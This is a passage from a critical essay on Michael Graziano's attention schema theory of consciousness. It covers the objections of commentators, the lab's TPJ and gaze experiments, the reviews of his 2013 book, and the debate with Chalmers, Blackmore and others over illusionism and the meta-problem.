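Chris Frith, who had proposed a link between consciousness and social life in the 1990s, pointed out that people automatically track where others are looking, without being aware of doing so. He concluded that representing attention doesn't have to involve awareness. He also asked what the *feeling* of being aware adds to the computation.

Graziano and Kastner answered the first point well. A model of Bill's attention attributes awareness to Bill. For Abel to be aware that he is tracking Bill, his brain also has to model his own attention to Bill, and often it won't. Their theory therefore predicts that people will do much of this tracking without being aware of it. But their reply doesn't address Frith's question about the feeling, and the later proposal about controlling attention doesn't answer it either.

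Koch objected that Abel can learn from Bill's gaze only where Bill is attending, which a simple map of locations could record. Conscious experience is full of details, such as texture and colour, that have little to do with location. A strong smell may seem to come from nowhere in particular. Patients with Balint's syndrome can't locate objects in a scene but are still conscious of whatever is at the centre of their gaze.

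Graziano and Kastner replied that people can attend to a smell or a thought as well as to a place, and that location is only one part of the model. This deals with smells, but it plays down how much their 2011 paper relied on location. They had used location to argue that awareness is a kind of perception, to explain why it feels like something, and to distinguish one's own mind from other people's. Their reply also doesn't discuss Balint's syndrome, though they could have said that patients with the syndrome lose track of where objects are but not of where their own awareness seems to come from.

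Rogier Kievit and Hilde Geurts proposed autism as a test, since autistic people often have difficulty inferring what others think and feel. If the same machinery handles awareness of one's own mental states, autistic people should have difficulty with that too. Consistent with this, about 50% of autistic people have severe difficulty experiencing their own emotions, compared with 10% of people in general. But Kievit and Geurts also cited evidence that one ability can be impaired without the other. In one study, autistic people showed as much empathy as other people once the researchers had accounted for difficulty experiencing one's own emotions.

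Graziano and Kastner welcomed the first kind of evidence and didn't discuss the second. Later in the same reply, they wrote that the theory does not predict that every autism-like social disability causes a loss of awareness. They can't count a deficit in autism as support and then treat its absence as irrelevant. Most of this evidence also concerns emotions, whereas the theory is about being aware of anything, including a colour or a sound.

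### Later experiments

Graziano's lab tested the idea of shared machinery more directly in *Attributing awareness to oneself and to others* (Kelly, Webb and colleagues, 2014). In the first stage, 50 people lay in a brain scanner and saw an object, such as a cupcake or a burning house, followed by a cartoon face, also called Kevin. They rated how aware Kevin was of the object on a scale from 1 to 3. Kevin looked either towards the object or away from it, and his expression either suited the object or didn't. People gave the top rating on 81% of trials when both clues suggested he was aware, and the bottom rating on 84% when both suggested he was unaware.

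Kelly and colleagues reasoned that an area that combines the two clues should be more active when the clues conflict. They compared trials where the clues conflicted and the rating fell in the middle with trials where the clues agreed and the rating matched them. The TPJ on both sides of the brain was more active in the conflicting trials, as were several areas further forward.

Between one and eight weeks later, 18 of these people returned for the second stage. A tiny dot appeared on the left, on the right or not at all, and they pressed a key if they saw it. A single magnetic pulse disrupted the left or right TPJ 0.2 seconds after the dot appeared. Kelly and colleagues aimed the pulse at the spot where each person's TPJ had been most active in the Kevin task or, as a control, at a spot two centimetres further forward. In the 13 people tested at the first spot, the pulse made them worse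 at detecting dots on the side of the screen opposite the pulse (p = 0.03). They found no such effect in the 14 people tested at the control spot (p = 0.75).

The design is clever because it uses each participant's judgements about someone else to choose where to disrupt the participant's own vision. But the samples are small, and Kelly and colleagues report no direct comparison of the effects at the two spots. An effect can be significant at one spot and not at the other without the two effects differing significantly. In the first stage, people took longer over the conflicting trials, about 1.7 seconds compared with 1.4, and there was no equally difficult task that didn't involve minds, so the TPJ may have been responding to hard decisions in general. The second stage doesn't isolate awareness, because the pulse could have disrupted attention to the dot.

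Webb, Igelström and colleagues (2016), in *Cortical networks involved in visual awareness independent of visual attention*, tried to separate awareness from attention. They scanned 25 people during a version of the lab's earlier task with a white spot and masking rings. People reported seeing the spot on 27% of trials when the rings followed quickly and on 80% when they came later. The spot drew a similar amount of attention in both conditions, speeding up responses on its side by 17 milliseconds in the first and 25 in the second, which wasn't a significant difference (p = 0.21).

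The TPJ showed the largest increase in activity when people were likely to see the spot. An area further up, which belongs to a network that controls attention, showed no significant increase. Graziano's theory predicts this pattern, except for the side of the brain. The main cluster in the left TPJ was 390 voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan), while the two on the right were 29 and 21. This fits poorly with the theory, which had emphasised the right side, and with the fact that neglect usually follows damage there.

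Morales and colleagues objected in 2017 that the experiment hadn't fully controlled attention. In *The temporoparietal junction and awareness* (2018), Graziano accepted that attention behaves differently with and without awareness. He maintained that researchers can still roughly match its level across the two conditions, and that an imbalance probably doesn't explain the result. His caution seems appropriate, because failing to find a difference of eight milliseconds among 25 people doesn't show that there was none. Participants also had to report on every trial whether they had seen the spot, so some of the activity may reflect the decision to answer yes.

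The left side stood out again in *Temporo-parietal cortex involved in modeling one's own and others' attention* (Guterstam, Bio and colleagues, 2021). People in a scanner read stories in which they or someone else attended to an object, either by choice or because it caught their attention. Guterstam and colleagues could tell which kind of attention a story described from patterns of activity in the left TPJ. Patterns in the left TPJ, the left STS and two other areas also showed whether the story was about the reader or another person. This suggests that the brain represents more about attention than where someone is looking. But reading about attention differs from attending, and the result doesn't show that people rely on these patterns for their own awareness.

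### Beams from the eyes

In Abel's model, something flows out of Bill towards the cup, and the lab has also studied whether people picture gaze this way. In *Toward a standard model of consciousness*, Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues (2019) point out that many people still believe a force or energy leaves the eyes when someone looks at something. They also cite a 2018 study from the lab, which found that people's behaviour fits this belief even when they say they don't hold it.

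Graziano and colleagues propose that everyone automatically models a mind as an invisible substance that has experiences, can flow out of the body and push on things. Experiments have ruled out the last two properties. More than a century ago, Titchener and Coover tested whether people can feel a stare, and found no such ability. They argue that subjective experience comes from the same crude model, and that scientists still take it literally only because no comparable experiment can debunk it.

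The gaze work supports an important claim of the theory, that people's model of attention can be physically absurd and still guide them. It gives less support to the conclusion about experience. A model can be wrong about beams and right about other things. This one also represents minds as holding information and causing people to act, and Graziano accepts both points. The gaze evidence also concerns how people picture *someone else's* attention. To apply it to experience, Graziano has to assume that people model their own attention the same way, which the brain studies were designed to test.

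## How reviewers, neuroscientists and philosophers received the book

Most reviewers liked the book. Library Journal, which librarians use to choose what to buy, gave it a starred review and called the theory "captivating and convincing". The reviewer thought the theory explained oddities such as out-of-body experiences, and that Graziano discussed free will, God and eternal life impartially. The short review raises no objections.

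The neuroscientist Aaron Schurger reviewed the book for *Science* in 2014, and Deric Bownds's *A intriguing take on consciousness as a perceptual construct* (2014) quotes the review at length. Schurger asks readers to imagine that a lifelike android copy of their best friend greets them and fools them for a few minutes, during which they perceive a conscious friend. He concludes that "my friend is conscious" need not be true or false, and that people become conscious when their brains make the same attribution to themselves. He compares consciousness to a story whose ink (neural activity) and subject (attention) are real, though the story itself need not be.

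The android example shows that people can perceive consciousness where there is none, but not that there is no fact about whether the android is conscious, since anyone who found the machinery would say they had been wrong. Graziano and Kastner's criterion also rules out consciousness in the android, because a prerecorded program has no model of its own attention. Schurger told Bernstein that the theory "pulls the rug out" from under existing beliefs. His praise isn't quite an outsider's, since he has a graduate degree from Princeton and later wrote a paper with Graziano defending the theory.

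Fleming heard about the theory from Schurger. He found it novel, testable and possibly "broadly correct", but called it "a plausible sketch, rather than a detailed model". He wanted to know how the brain does the modelling and when attention should occur without awareness. Graziano and Webb took up both questions the following year.

Fleming also thought Graziano stretched the theory too far. The book treats free will as one more element of conscious experience, but Fleming couldn't see how a model of attention would give people the sense of causing their own actions. He suggested that this sense might come from a separate model of decision-making, a "decision schema". When commentators made similar proposals in 2020, Graziano agreed that the brain must model many aspects of itself besides attention, which largely concedes Fleming's point about free will.

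Graziano and Fleming also disagreed about metacognition. Graziano had argued that his theory isn't metacognitive because it explains the property of being aware, not just the abstract knowledge that one is aware. Fleming replied that metacognition needn't be abstract, and that a model of another cognitive process is "inherently metacognitive". The dispute matters because it suggests a way to test the theory. Fleming noted that researchers had done little work on how well people monitor their own attention.

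Bownds enjoyed the book but was "dumbfounded" that it never mentions the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had also argued that the brain mistakes its model of itself for reality. The two theories overlap only partly. Chalmers points out in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018) that Metzinger's models mainly explain false beliefs about the self, whereas Graziano wants to explain beliefs about experience. Chalmers also observes that people who propose such theories often don't acknowledge one another's work. Graziano and colleagues did cite Metzinger in 2019, and Metzinger wrote one of the commentaries on their paper.

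### Young children and false beliefs

Orgeron praised the book's clarity and its "remarkable level of humility", but objected to its use of false-belief tasks. In these tasks, someone moves an object without another person's knowledge, and a child has to say where that person will look for it. Children under about five can't do this reliably. Graziano uses the tasks to argue that the TPJ and STS help people model other minds. Orgeron complained that he describes how "people" perform without mentioning age. If awareness required the ability these tasks measure, young children would not be conscious.

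Graziano can reject that condition. He and Kastner describe awareness as a model of attention in *Awareness as a perceptual model of attention*, their reply to the 2011 commentaries. Following someone's attention seems to demand less than working out what that person falsely believes. A two-year-old might know that her mother is looking at a biscuit tin without understanding that her mother is wrong about what is in it. In 2020, Graziano also attributed an attention schema to most mammals and birds, because they control their attention well. He was disagreeing with Dennett, who thought that humans need one and dogs don't.

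Orgeron's objection therefore doesn't defeat the theory, though it does weaken the book's use of false-belief tasks as evidence.

The general public was more hostile. Bernstein's article in Princeton's alumni magazine drew several critical letters. One reader cited near-death experiences, and another said that Graziano could not prove that the brain is only a data-processing device. D. Matthew Thurber argued that anyone who calls consciousness a delusion has relied on thoughts and perceptions to reach that view. Philosophers have made more careful versions of Thurber's objection.

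### The meta-problem and illusionism

In 2018, Chalmers named the *meta-problem* of consciousness, which is to explain why people think there is a hard problem. Saying things like "I can't see how consciousness could be physical" is behaviour, so Chalmers counts the meta-problem among the easy problems, which scientists can solve by finding the right mechanism in the brain. He asks that the explanation not mention consciousness, because otherwise scientists would have to solve the hard problem first.

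A post on the SelfAwarePatterns blog, *The magic step and the crucial fork* (2019), credits Graziano with describing the meta-problem before Chalmers named it. The book does begin from a very similar question. But Chalmers traces the strategy to Hobbes, Hume and Kant, and he had offered his own solution in the 1990s. He also thinks Graziano "says surprisingly little" about the meta-problem. In his reading, the book sometimes calls awareness "ethereal" without really explaining why a model of attention would describe it that way.

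People who think that solving the meta-problem would also dispose of the hard problem are usually illusionists. *Illusionism*, named by the philosopher Keith Frankish, is the view that experience as introspection presents it does not exist. Chalmers distinguishes strong illusionists, who deny that there is any experience, from weak illusionists, who accept that there is experience but deny that it has some of the properties it seems to have, such as being non-physical. He rejects illusionism but says he would be an illusionist if he were a materialist.

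Chalmers doubts that a simplified self-model is enough to make people puzzled about consciousness. People also have a model of their own beliefs. Someone who believes that Canberra is in Australia can report the belief without knowing anything about the neurons involved, yet the belief doesn't seem like a ghostly essence. The philosopher David Armstrong had compared the way the mind seems non-physical to a stage trick in which a sheet hides a woman's head and she looks headless. Chalmers answers that people often see a body whose head is hidden, perhaps behind someone else's, and it doesn't usually look headless.

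The philosopher François Kammerer raised a similar problem, which Graziano (2019) tried to solve in *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious*. Graziano points out that the brain's model of a tap on the shoulder contains nothing about taste, and that people treat taste as irrelevant to the tap rather than concluding that it has a taste they haven't discovered. He thinks weight and hardness seem irrelevant to awareness for the same reason. The attention schema does give awareness a rough location inside the body, so awareness resembles a ghost, which has a location but isn't made of anything.

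This reply explains why nobody wonders how much awareness weighs, but not why awareness seems mysterious, since nobody is puzzled that a tap on the shoulder has no taste. It also doesn't solve the problem about beliefs, because people's model of their own beliefs presumably contains nothing about weight either.

### Is awareness the schema or what it describes?

Graziano's slogan is that awareness is a model of attention. In a passage of the book that Fleming quotes (p. 25), he writes that the brain constructs a description of attention and that "awareness is that description". Taken literally, this means awareness is the attention schema. But people who say they are aware of an apple mean that they have a mental grasp of it, which is what the description depicts, not that their brain contains a description. Chalmers therefore takes the slogan to mean that people's model *of awareness* is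 really a simplified model of attention.

Whether awareness exists depends on what it is. If awareness is the schema, it exists as information in the brain. If it is the ethereal grasp that the schema depicts, it doesn't exist, because nothing in the brain fits that description. It could also be attention itself, which exists but isn't ethereal. Chalmers thinks the choice among these options is partly verbal, since people could agree about everything in the brain and disagree only about which part to call consciousness. But he finds it especially implausible to call the schema consciousness, because consciousness seems to be what people's models of themselves are about.

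In his 2019 reply, Graziano didn't choose. He referred Chalmers to chapter 3 of the book and said that the theory "does not easily pin down what, exactly, awareness itself is". He said this was because it is "an engineering theory", which explains how a machine comes to claim that it is conscious, much as an engineer might explain how a car drives.

This is a reasonable position for someone who only wants to explain what people report. It is harder to reconcile with the book's central claim that awareness *is* information. If the theory leaves open what awareness is, Graziano needs a further argument for that claim.

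Chalmers also questioned whether consciousness is a model of attention. He thinks people seem to themselves to be aware of everything they perceive, whether or not they attend to it, which is why the idea of unconscious perception sounds odd at first. He would call consciousness a model of *representation* instead. Graziano replied that reports of awareness vary with attention rather than with everything the brain represents. Similarly, an arm schema is a model of the arm, rather than of moving objects in general, because it tracks the arm.

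Graziano has the better case here, since what a model tracks is good evidence of what it models. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because attention strengthens some of the brain's representations, and a model of only the strongest ones would track attention too.

### Does the theory leave experience out?

The most common philosophical objection is that Graziano explains why people *claim* to have experiences but not why they have them. Chalmers argues that the hard problem arises as long as there is something it is like to be a person, even if experience is physical and describable. Weak illusionists accept that there is, so they still have to explain why. Strong illusionists avoid the problem but have to deny that anyone feels pain, and Chalmers thinks people obviously do.

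He admits that this won't persuade an illusionist, who expects people to find it obvious. An illusionist can also argue that if the brain's model of itself fully explains why people believe they feel pain, their belief isn't evidence that they do. Chalmers answers that a physicist could explain why people believe in tables by describing only particles. This wouldn't be evidence against tables, because they are made of those particles. Experience might likewise be part of the process that makes people believe in it.

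Chalmers concedes that some discomfort remains. If scientists can explain nearly everything about the belief without mentioning experience, it starts to look like a coincidence that the belief is true. This is the best argument for Graziano's view, and it is strongest against people who think experience is something beyond the brain's processing.

In 2020, several commentators, including the philosophers David Rosenthal and Rocco Gennaro, raised the objection again. Graziano repeated his argument from report and added that, because the brain simplifies whatever it describes, the consciousness people think they have must differ from the one they actually have.

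That conclusion is plausible but modest. The arm schema is simplified too, but the arm exists and has roughly the shape the schema gives it. To show that no feeling lies behind the description, Graziano also has to show that only attention does. His evidence is that awareness and attention nearly always go together, but someone who thinks attention helps to produce experience would expect the same.

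Graziano also tries to explain why his view is hard to believe. In the 2019 paper, he imagines a girl pretending to be a puppy. She knows that she isn't one, because her body schema, eyesight and memories all indicate that she is human. If a scientist could rewrite all that information, the girl would sincerely believe that she was a puppy. Someone might then convince her intellectually that puppies don't understand English, but she would still feel like a puppy. Graziano thinks that people who accept his theory are in the same position, because they can't rewrite their own attention schema.

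An automatic model can't be the whole explanation. The brain's model of colour is just as automatic, yet, as Chalmers notes, most people accept quite easily that objects don't really have the colours they seem to have. They find it much harder to accept that their own pain doesn't really have the qualities it seems to have.

In *Consciousness explained or described?* (2022), Schurger and Graziano defend the theory by distinguishing explanations from descriptions. Newton's law of gravity describes how masses attract each other without explaining why. Schurger and Graziano think global workspace theory, integrated information theory and higher-order thought theory are also descriptions, because each specifies when consciousness occurs but not why. Galileo explained both what the Earth does and why the Sun *seems* to go round it. Schurger and Graziano think the attention schema theory also explains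 an appearance, which is people's belief that they have *qualia*, the felt qualities of experience.

They admit that the theory doesn't explain qualia themselves and that many people find this "unsatisfactory". But they hold rival theories to a different standard. They grant that global workspace theory explains the attentional blink, a brief lapse in which people miss something they would otherwise have seen, but dismiss this because it doesn't explain experience. Explaining people's beliefs about experience doesn't explain experience either, unless there is nothing else to explain. In his handbook chapter *The Attention Schema Theory of Consciousness*, Graziano says that his theory has no "metaphysical gap" because it contains nothing metaphysical. Critics who think that experience is real would say that he has avoided the gap by changing the question.

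### From "real" to "overtly illusionist"

The psychologist Susan Blackmore, by contrast, criticized Graziano for not being illusionist enough, though she was writing about his later work. She reviewed his 2019 book, *Rethinking Consciousness* (Blackmore 2019), and wrote one of the 2020 commentaries on the paper by Graziano and colleagues. She called the theory "an important advance" but wished he would admit that it was a form of illusionism. She noted that he had avoided the word because he thought that calling consciousness an illusion was "the kiss of death for a theory".

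Blackmore also thought that Graziano sometimes forgot his own view. In his 2019 book, he complains that global workspace theory doesn't explain how information in the workspace gets conscious experience "attached to it". She replies that if his theory is right, consciousness isn't something that can be attached to information.

Blackmore thought the 2019 paper made this worse. Graziano and colleagues call the information that wins the brain's competition *i-consciousness*, and the mysterious inner essence that people believe in *m-consciousness*. In their account, i-consciousness exists and m-consciousness is the brain's imperfect model of it. In her commentary, Blackmore warned that the shared name would encourage readers to think that information about an apple is already conscious once it is in the workspace, before the brain has modelled anything.

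Her best counterexample is the driver who arrives home remembering a conversation but nothing about the road. The driver's brain must have attended closely to the traffic, so she asks why the driver doesn't report having been conscious of it. The example is also a problem for the 2013 theory, under which attention without awareness should be poorly controlled, because the driver stopped at the red lights. Graziano could answer that the driver was aware of the road and forgot, which the driver's later report can't rule out.

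Graziano's descriptions of the theory have changed over the years. In a passage Chalmers quotes from page 17 of the 2013 book, he suggests that "there is no hard problem" and that the vividness of experience may be part of a descriptive model. He still treats awareness as real, in the sense that the information is real. But in an *Aeon* article that August, quoted by Bernstein, he called subjective experience "something like a myth that the brain tells itself". Chalmers reports that by 2016 Graziano was resisting the illusionist label. In 2019, Graziano wrote that people could see the theory as illusionist and that it was especially close to Dennett's, but that it might not fit the category perfectly.

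Graziano gave his clearest reason for being reluctant to call awareness an illusion in his 2020 reply. He argued that a person with two arms who says "I have an arm" isn't under an illusion, even though the brain's model of the arm is crude. Likewise, a person who claims to be aware does have attention, which the brain also models crudely. He preferred to call awareness a *caricature*, because a caricature is a distorted but useful picture of something real, though he didn't mind if others called the theory illusionist.

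By 2024, Graziano himself was calling his theory illusionist. In *Illusionism Big and Small*, which he dedicated to Dennett, he writes that it is the only theory he knows of in cognitive neuroscience that is "overtly illusionist". But he now uses illusionism as an umbrella term for any theory on which consciousness "is not exactly what we think it is". He lists as a separate hypothesis the view that there is nothing at all behind people's claims to be conscious, and he still suggests "caricature" as the better word.

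The label has therefore changed more than the theory. Graziano has held throughout that attention is real and that people misdescribe it. In Chalmers's terms, this looks like weak illusionism, which leaves the hard problem unsolved. When Graziano says that there is no inner feeling to explain, he sounds like a strong illusionist, who must then say what happens when someone is in pain.

### The theory's standing

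The theory has become well known, but most people who hear about it don't accept it. Graziano told Prospect, in *How Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano uncovers the magic of the human consciousness* (2020), that only a minority of any audience accepts it and the rest are "utterly unconvinced". The interviewer, who had doubted the theory before coming to accept it, compared the change to suddenly seeing the picture in a magic-eye puzzle.

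In 2022, Schurger and Graziano still called the attention schema theory "a relative newcomer" and gave the global workspace, integrated information and higher-order theories as examples of popular accounts. Closer to Truth's *Graziano's Attention Schema Theory*, an entry in a catalogue of theories of consciousness, presents it as a theory in its own right and repeats Graziano's description of consciousness as a "self-caricature". In 2024, Graziano wrote that almost all theories of consciousness assume there is an inner experience to explain, which puts his own in a small minority.

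In their 2026 review, Thorat and Chopra are more favorable to the proposed link between awareness and the control of attention than to the idea that the link explains experience.
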